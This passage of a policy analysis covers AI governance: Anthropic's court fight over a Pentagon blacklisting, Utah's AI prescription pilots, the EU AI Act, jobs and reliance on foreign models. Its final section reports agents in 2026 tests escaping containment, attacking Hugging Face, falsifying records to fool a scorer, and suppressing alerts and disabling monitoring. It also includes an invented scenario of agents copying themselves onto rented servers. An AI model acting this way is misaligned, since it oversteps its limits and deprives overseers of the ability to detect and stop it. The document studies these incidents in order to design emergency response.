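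An order to retrain a model, for example to stop it refusing certain requests, has the weakest legal basis. Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply such a model and that the order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, though the courts have not settled how far the amendment protects a model's training. The government's best reply would have been that Anthropic already made special versions of Claude for national security customers, so adapting models was a service it performed. Even if the government won, it would depend on unwilling engineers to do difficult work well. The power to prioritize orders is much better suited to getting computing capacity or existing products quickly.

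### Two laws and two courts

The designation relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
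| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |

#### The ruling in California

Section 3252 allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The defence secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

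Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the statute concerns covert sabotage, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, supplied the risk assessment instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered milder measures.

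The government's reasons also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of future updates. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not reach a model once it was running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new model before using it. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the ban on all commercial activity.

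#### The ruling in Washington

The 2018 act gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In April the court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

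At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said that the main issue was trust and that the Pentagon had chosen the designation over milder measures because it had to act quickly (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). That urgency is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own timetable, which let it keep using Claude for up to six months.

The court nevertheless upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 act does not require bad motives or secrecy. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. The majority based its decision on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.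 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing from the act's text and its history in Congress that it was meant for deceptive, intentionally subversive conduct.

The two rulings can technically coexist, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary", but the dissent is more convincing. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests it means something worse than imposing a licence condition. Many software licences contain restrictions, and under the majority's reading, as Henderson pointed out, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk just by being willing and able to enforce one that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

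The majority had a reasonable concern about judges running military supply. A model is hard to inspect, and a new version can behave differently from the last. But this is true of every developer's models, so it does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

#### Where the case stands

Lin's ruling permanently bars the administration from enforcing the measures she found unlawful, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 act in force. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of technology purchases that the act covers, including purchases through subcontractors, but it can't stop its suppliers from using Claude in unrelated work.

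Some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products anyway. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider whether to give up the products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Cautious contractors that give them up will be doing voluntarily much of what Hegseth had no power to order.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many, but the split vote and the importance of the question also make a rehearing more likely.

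### Buying as a way to make policy

Purchasing rules take effect quickly. Hegseth needed only a memo to require "any lawful use" in every new AI contract. After Trump's post on 27 February, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform the same day, and the Treasury had removed them from its systems by the end of the following week. A law to do the same might have taken years. Governments can also use purchasing rules to quickly secure better security or safety tests, and they can ask for more than the law requires because a supplier is free to decline the contract.

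Anthropic could refuse the contract, but doing so put its business with other customers at risk. It told the court that the measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. A government that can threaten losses on that scale can use contracts to control companies in ways that no legislature has approved. This also puts pressure on companies that never sell to the government, because they can see what happens to a supplier that argues with it in public.

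The government's later conduct makes punishment the most plausible explanation. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. It would be strange for the government to do this with a company it considered a likely saboteur. Rozenshtein noted that in June Hegseth celebrated the export order against Anthropic's newest models as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

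A few rules would keep most of the speed and make abuse harder:

- The government should publish its contract terms in advance and apply them to every supplier.
- If a supplier refuses the terms, the normal consequence should be losing that contract.
- Wider exclusion should require evidence of a security risk, assessed by someone outside the negotiations.
- The supplier should see the evidence and have a chance to answer before the exclusion starts, unless there is a real emergency.

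The "any lawful use" clause would pass the first test because it applied to all AI suppliers, but the blacklisting would fail the other three.

These rules would not settle who should decide how the military uses AI. Anthropic's prohibitions were a poor substitute for a law, because the company could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed them and any rival could offer a contract without them. "Any lawful use" is also a weak safeguard where the law is out of date. If Congress wants to prohibit AI-assisted mass surveillance or set conditions for autonomous weapons, it can write limits that apply to any model the Pentagon buys and pay inspectors to check compliance.

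A country without its own leading developers has less bargaining power. It could negotiate jointly with other countries, as EU members did for Covid-19 vaccines, and insist on several months' notice before a supplier withdraws a model. It could also keep an open-weight model on its own servers as a backup for its most important services, where nobody abroad could switch it off.

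## Spreading AI through the economy and managing its costs

A government can tell its own offices to start or stop using AI. It influences clinics, factories and schools less directly, by changing what the law allows, what public money pays for and who is liable when something goes wrong.

### Which uses to promote, permit or forbid

Most uses of AI need no special decision. The European Commission thinks the vast majority of AI systems in the EU, such as spam filters and the AI in video games, pose little or no risk, and the AI Act adds no rules for them.

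For the remaining uses, the government should forbid any that would do harm even if the system worked perfectly, because testing can't prevent that harm. A flawless system for scoring citizens' behaviour, for example, would oppress people more efficiently than a faulty one. If the harm comes from mistakes, as with a tool that prescribes drugs, the government can permit the use on conditions that, as in its own agencies, get stricter as the possible harm grows. Public money makes most sense for uses that benefit many people besides the buyer, such as software that detects disease outbreaks.

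Sector regulators usually set the conditions for using AI, because a wrong answer has different consequences in a bank than in a hospital and because they already have the power to license, inspect and punish. Britain made this its general approach in 2023, when it asked existing regulators to apply five shared principles instead of creating a new AI regulator. But some products don't fit clearly under any one regulator, such as a companion chatbot that gives medical advice, and small regulators can rarely afford AI specialists. A central office can lend them specialists while leaving decisions to the regulators.

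### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has had such an office since 2024. It can suspend a state rule for one company's product, but only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice or end it at any time.

One agreement, which runs until 5 October 2027, lets an app from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The app can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away people with severe acne and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

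1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The state office's own outline differs somewhat, with two physicians approving each prescription at first and monthly samples of at least 10% at the end. After a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review. The return to full review is probably the scheme's best feature, because officials can relax supervision more safely if a bad result automatically restores it.

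Patients keep their right to sue. A licensed physician's name is on every prescription, and the company must either insure against the AI's mistakes or set aside its own money to cover them.

#### What should count as evidence

A tool like Nolla's can leave the first stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and never misses a "hard stop", a condition that requires it to refuse or call a doctor. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. That rate would be too low for another Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement there on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The lower threshold for Nolla is reasonable because the wrong acne cream rarely does lasting damage.

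Agreement is still an incomplete measure. A physician who sees the AI's answer first may simply accept it, so for some patients the physician should decide before seeing it. The agreement rate also gives a slightly wrong dose the same weight as a dangerous drug. Small trials can also miss rare harms. If a tool seriously injures one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one injury is about 10% among 100 patients and 39% among 500. The early stages can therefore rule out frequent mistakes, but only long-term monitoring and patients' complaints will reveal rare ones.

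A scheme should also have to show that it helps people. In Utah's first pilot, the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 drugs. After about three months, the pilot had produced no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the office had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. It would be better to measure waiting times and missed doses from the start, since a tool that doesn't help isn't worth even a small risk.

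The state later improved one of Doctronic's tests. Originally the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions, even though success with blood pressure pills is little evidence of success with asthma inhalers. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions.

#### Who has to agree

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and in April urged the state to suspend it. The board argued that each refill is a clinical decision, because a patient's condition or other medicines may have changed. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every refill. That was a good reason to let the pilot continue, but it didn't justify starting without consulting the board. The board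 now has a working group that reviews new proposals.

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend on federal regulators continuing to hold back, which could change under new leadership.

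Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Ten years is too long for an experiment, because by then the company and its customers would treat the exemption as permanent.

### The EU's lists

Utah decides case by case, while the EU lists uses in advance and applies the same rules to every company.

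| | Banned uses | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Social scoring, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, reading emotions at work or school | Sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring credit, assessing visa applications |
| Rule | No sale or use, with narrow exceptions | Risk assessment, good data, activity logs, human oversight |
| Start | February 2025; the newest ban in December 2026 | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
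| How to add a use | New legislation | The Commission can act alone within eight listed areas, if the risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed |

The newest of the nine bans covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company can still sell a general image generator that has adequate safeguards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

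Companies can use the lists to see which rules apply to them before they invest, which Utah's private negotiations don't allow. But the EU postponed the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, because the technical standards weren't ready. Until those duties take effect, Europeans rejected by a hiring algorithm must rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data. Enforcement of the bans has also been slow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action a year after the bans took effect.

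The Commission has to review both lists every year. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member countries saw no need for changes, mainly because they had so little experience with the rules. But the Commission consulted them in May and June 2025 and published the report a year later, after legislators had already agreed on the ban on sexual images. A yearly review that relies on year-old answers is too slow, so officials also need a way to respond when a new harm spreads within weeks.

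### Paying for adoption and supply

Governments can also fund research and training, lend computing power and help companies build data centres, since allowing people to use AI doesn't ensure that they will use it well.

America's main public computing programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, the Wilson Center reports. It combines resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, and is a fairly cheap way to help universities that can't afford their own chips. The Labor Department has also announced about $50 million in grants for rapid retraining. Assuming retraining costs $5,000 a person, the grants would train only about 10,000 people in a country with more than 160 million workers.

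Data centres can use a federal process that coordinates permits for large projects. One site in Richmond and one in Ohio have joined it, but the Wilson Center found no evidence yet of shorter waits. The Energy Department has offered about $1.9 billion for better transmission lines, and regulators have told all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large customers.

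Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president support new production capacity with loans, loan guarantees and promises to buy a product. Before offering most of this support, the president must find that the product is essential to national defence and that industry can't reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help. President Biden made such a finding in 2022 for transformers and other grid equipment, which data centres also need. A finding for the data centres themselves would be harder to justify, since technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on them. Congress must also provide the money and keep renewing Title III, which has the same December deadline as section 705.

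#### The November votes

Local voters may oppose data centres even when the federal government supports them. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists electricity bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons.

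These places may not be typical, because people mostly organise votes where a project is already unpopular. Still, the results are too one-sided to dismiss. Faster federal permits won't solve the problem, since local governments control zoning, and the White House's proposal to Congress would leave that power with the states. It would be better to make developers pay for the grid upgrades they need, limit their water use and share tax revenue with the neighbours.

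#### More code, fewer products

More AI use doesn't automatically produce more useful output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Part of the gap may be temporary, because companies need time to reorganise testing and review. Some of the extra code may also improve existing products without leading to a new release. Even so, the result suggests that the number of people using AI is a poor measure of an adoption policy. A government that accepts Ding's argument that adoption is the real race should measure finished work, such as patients treated or permits issued. It should also pay to fix whatever is delaying that work, which may be a shortage of inspectors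 rather than software.

### Jobs

The American job market was weak in 2026, but there was no mass unemployment. In November the unemployment rate was 4.0% and the economy lost 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

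The true effect could be smaller, since some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or larger, since the count leaves out freelancers who lost customers and people, probably young, whom companies never hired. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. These jobs raise total employment, but a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician, and many of the jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

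Governments could cheaply collect better data on how AI affects jobs. Since 2025, New York has asked companies to state on their mass-layoff notices whether automation was a cause. Other governments could do the same and also track hiring by age and occupation.

Unemployment insurance is the obvious first defence because it already exists and pays people whatever the cause of their layoff. In most American states it lasts up to 26 weeks, and a federal programme adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high. It fits AI job losses imperfectly because freelancers and new graduates usually can't claim it, though Congress temporarily covered the self-employed during the pandemic. A government could write a similar extension now, to start automatically if unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI passed a set level, and it would cost almost nothing if the losses never came.

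Retraining has a mixed record, partly because officials are bad at guessing which jobs will grow. Programmes that train people for specific jobs with local employers have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of these programmes and found substantial gains in earnings. But if AI spreads quickly across office work, the jobs may change before the trainees finish. Income support should therefore come first, with retraining where employers have vacancies.

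### Harm to consumers

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

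Consumer-protection law suits these cases well. Every American state bans deceptive business practices, and an attorney general can usually win by showing that a company's claims were likely to mislead people. The state doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. It can ask for penalties and changes to the product. Some states, including Utah in 2024, have made clear that these laws cover AI.

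Product liability law lets people seek compensation for harm caused by a product. They normally have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Causation is difficult to prove when the person was already ill or in despair. American courts haven't decided whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but the parties settled before trial.

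The EU's new product liability directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses to disclose evidence, the court can presume that its product was defective. This rule is sensible for AI because the developer holds the records and the injured person usually can't inspect the model. A country without AI developers can adopt the rule too, as long as it requires foreign companies to have a local representative whom people can sue.

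### Countries that depend on foreign models

The American order of June 2026 that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came without warning or a transition period, according to CEPA, a transatlantic think tank. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the order came three days after Fable 5's launch. Few foreign organisations can have relied on the model by then, so the practical damage was probably small. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would do much more harm, and allies now know that Washington is willing to issue one. European leaders met President Trump and AI executives at the G7 summit days later, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order.

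Allied governments can reduce this risk in four ways:

| Option | Effect of a foreign shutdown order | Remaining weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract guaranteeing access | Service probably stops | The order overrides the contract | Low |
| Open-weight model at home | Installed copies keep running | Months behind the best models | Millions for a backup |
| Shared compute | Shared chips keep running | Partners may compete for them in a crisis | Billions, divided among members |
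| Own developers | Domestic models keep running | Imported chips; may fall behind | Billions every year |

**Contracts** can protect customers from a supplier's own decisions but give little protection from its government's. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services. But a lawsuit could easily take longer than the 18 days the June shutdown lasted. A stronger contract would put a copy of the model on servers in the customer's country. Like Claude on the Pentagon's systems, that copy should be out of the supplier's reach and keep running after a shutdown order. Developers will agree only if they trust the customer to protect the model's weights.

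Open-weight models are the cheapest effective protection. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of two ordinary AI servers, which together have 16 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Serving a whole country would take far more chips, but a small system could keep the most important services running. Several countries are building on such models, including Singapore, whose national programme uses Alibaba's Qwen. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, a government should test them for censorship and hidden flaws before relying on them.

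**Shared compute** lets several countries run or adapt models that none could afford alone. The countries need to agree beforehand who gets priority when they all want the chips at once. A shared centre can also negotiate with developers for the whole group. In July 2026 the European Commission promised a plan to secure access to advanced AI for cybersecurity, along with a platform where hospitals, banks and power companies can test it safely.

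Relying on domestic AI developers gives a country the most control but costs the most. A British group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and the EU is considering a law to expand its cloud and AI capacity. RUSI doubts that such projects would bring real independence. They would still need advanced chips that the United States can restrict, and a model that falls a year behind will be hard to sell outside government.

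For most countries, the best combination is two foreign suppliers and a tested open-weight model as a backup. Only a large economy or a group of countries could sustain a frontier developer. Smaller countries would do better to train specialists who can test, adapt and run models built elsewhere, because they need those people whichever option they choose.

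## Preparing for AI systems that escape human control

A backup that protects a hospital from a foreign shutdown order also helps if a developer has to switch off its own model because the model has stopped following instructions. Few governments have a plan for that second emergency. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response.

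### Degrees of lost control

Loss of control can range from an agent that leaves its test environment to a system that nobody can ever stop. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades cases by how severe they are and how long they last. The examples in the table are invented.

| Degree | Example | Can people regain control? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | An agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's network | Yes, fairly cheaply, once somebody notices |
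| Bounded loss of control | Copies of a model run on rented servers in several countries and disrupt hospitals | Yes, at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | A system defeats every attempt to stop it | No |

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) mainly distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. If it is impossible, only protection built beforehand can help, such as keeping AI away from power station controls. An emergency plan is mainly for the costly cases and for stopping deviations before they become costly.

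### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. Flaws in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents started looking for ways to cheat.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

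The dates in OpenAI's technical report show several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and disconnect it |
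| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and links the two incidents |

The company acted on 5 July, but its incident response leaders did not know how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the system but missed the larger problem. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

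Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had entered outside companies' systems, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A contractor had mistakenly given these models internet access, so they did not have to break out. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it judged that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real, but found no attempt to hide what they did.

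These incidents are good evidence that leading companies can fail to contain their agents, and that a developer may not notice for more than a week. They are much weaker evidence about more serious degrees of loss of control. OpenAI's agents depended on models running on the company's own servers, and the attack faded on 12 July after many of their runs ended. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done, but these were small trials, and the reasoning behind the falsifications was about fooling an automatic scorer rather than people.

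METR's investigation was also limited because its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. Their remit did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the report offers no reassurance on that point. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI later reported, in October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is more worrying than the falsified transcripts, because the ability to shut a system down is of little use if nobody knows when to do it.

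### An emergency plan in seven steps

The table shows who could take each decision in the United States today.

| Step | Decision | Who can take it | Existing instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is this an ordinary fault or a loss of control? | The developer | Its own monitoring |
| Notify | Whom to tell, and how soon | The developer | State AI laws, cyber-reporting rules |
| Take charge | Which agency leads | The White House | Presidential Policy Directive 41 |
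| Contain | Which accounts, servers and links to cut off | Cloud and network operators, judges, sometimes the president | Customer contracts, warrants, section 606 |
| Shut down | Whether to stop the model for everyone | The developer, and indirectly the commerce secretary | Export letter |
| Restore | Which services come back first | Operators, governors, the president | Stafford Act |
| Investigate | What happened, and who sees the evidence | The developer, courts, attorneys general | Lawsuits and subpoenas |

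Detection depends almost entirely on developers. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting bad behaviour in one transcript is very different from raising a useful alarm across millions. In June the alarm worked, but the staff who received it let the test continue. A company could remove that choice by stopping the run automatically after any unauthorised contact with an outside system and requiring a senior person to restart it.

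A government also needs a scale for judging what developers report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in live use. The July attack fits neither level well, since it started in a test and ended in another company's live systems. A better scale would grade an incident by where the harm falls.

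Current notification rules would have missed much of this. Under California's SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. It can also count if a model deceives its developer, but only when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. The EU's code of practice for large models is stricter and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill, would allow seven days. But OpenAI's agents took only three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's servers. The first notice should be a phone call to a duty officer within an hour or two, followed by a written report.

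Directive 41, from 2016, divides the work in a major cyber incident. The FBI pursues the attacker, CISA helps the victims, and the intelligence agencies support both. This division suits attacks directed by people, but it fits an escaped AI system less well because the developer is a suspect, a witness and the only organisation that fully understands the system. The directive also gives CAISI no role. China has at least listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in a national emergency plan from February 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

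#### Who can order a server cut off?

Existing law is least suited to the containment step. Cloud companies can usually suspend customers who break their terms, and most would probably cooperate in an obvious emergency. But if the evidence is unclear, or other customers would lose service, a company may want an order that protects it from lawsuits.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is sometimes called an internet kill switch, but it probably doesn't reach most AI data centres. After proclaiming a war, a disaster or another national emergency, the president may close radio stations, which could include mobile phone masts, or put them under government control. The power also covers other devices that emit radio waves, but only those that could serve as navigational aids at more than five miles, which hardly describes AI chips. Data centres mostly connect through fibre-optic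 cables. Section 606(d) covers wired communication, but it requires a war or the threat of one. Even if a court read these powers broadly, closing a network would also cut off the hospitals and emergency services that use it.

A search warrant is more precise. In 2021, a federal judge issued one that let the FBI delete malicious software from hundreds of hacked private computers without asking each owner first. A similar warrant might let the FBI remove an escaped agent's tools, but the FBI would need grounds to suspect a crime, and most computer crimes require a person who meant to break in. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is no better, because it requires a foreign threat.

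Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a much better fit. Its definition of an emergency includes events that threaten serious damage to human welfare by disrupting money, energy, health care or communications, whatever the cause. If the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate, ministers can make temporary regulations, which could require a British data centre to disconnect a customer. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. No government has used this power, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so officials would have to work out the details under pressure. The regulations also could not shut down a model running in a data centre abroad.

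#### Shutting down and recovering

The US government's closest thing to a shutdown power is the export letter it sent to Anthropic in June. Representative Lieu calls this "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". It would have been useless during the July attack, because the model behind most of that attack was a research prototype with no customers in the US or abroad.

The Stafford Act of 1988 lets the president send federal help for recovery, normally when a governor asks for it. The Act defines a "major disaster" as a natural catastrophe or, regardless of cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A failure of hospital software would therefore count only as an "emergency", which brings less aid, initially limited to $5 million. The president can exceed the limit but has to tell Congress.

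Hospitals, banks and utilities would do most of the recovery work. Jackson compares AI incidents to fires, which can start small and spread or engulf a whole factory from the start, and argues that companies, local authorities and national governments all have to prepare. A hospital that has practised working from paper records for a day can cope with an AI failure, a cyberattack or a power cut.

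### An invented 72-hour exercise

An exercise is the easiest way to find out who thinks they would be in charge if an AI system escaped human control. RAND's exercises on AGI cast participants as the president's senior security advisers, but an exercise on loss of control should also include an on-call engineer and a cloud company's lawyer, who would make some of the first decisions. The exercise would be much more useful if anyone who gave an order had to name the law that authorizes it.

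Suppose an American developer uses AI agents to write software. At hour 0, it finds that some of the agents have rented servers from a cloud company, in the United States and abroad, and are running copies of their model there. The extra load disrupts a payments firm and 40 hospitals that use the same machines. The developer can stop the agents on its own servers but not the copies. The table compares a country without a plan with one that has settled each question in advance.

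| Decision | Made at hour, no plan | Made at hour, with plan | What causes the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents on the developer's servers? | 6 | 1 | The engineer looks for a manager willing to halt an expensive project |
| Tell the government and the cloud company? | 14 | 2 | Lawyers debate whether any law requires it |
| Which agency leads? | 22 | 3 | The FBI, CISA and the Commerce Department each hold their own call |
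| Cut off the American servers? | 35 | 6 | The cloud company wants a written order, and nobody can find a clear power to issue one |
| Suspend the public version of the model? | 41 | 9 | Officials draft an export letter until the developer agrees to a pause |
| Cut off the servers abroad? | 53 | 18 | Nobody knows whom to call in the host country |
| Reconnect the hospitals? | 66 | 30 | No agency has the job of declaring the systems safe |

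Without a plan, the last known copy stops 35 hours later than it would with one. If the number of copies doubled every ten hours, it would grow about 11-fold in that time. Nobody tells the developer to preserve evidence, so by hour 72 it has rebuilt several machines and erased their logs.

The largest delay, ten of the 35 hours, comes from the American cloud servers. Shortening it probably requires a statute letting a named official order a data centre to isolate a customer for, say, 72 hours, with compensation for mistakes and quick review by a judge. But the first three decisions account for 19 hours, which can be saved without legislation. The developer can write a stopping rule, the two companies and the government can exchange duty officers' numbers, and the White House can name a lead agency now.

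A country without leading developers would probably enter this exercise at hour 41, when someone in Washington tries to reach its government. It cannot stop the original model, but if it passes the necessary law, it has full authority over the data centres on its territory. It should name a contact who answers at any hour and check that its cloud companies can identify and isolate a customer within minutes.

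### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would settle the question of who can order a shutdown. It works like this:

1. Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security writes rules requiring large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts.
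2. A developer reports a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.
3. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary can order a response in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
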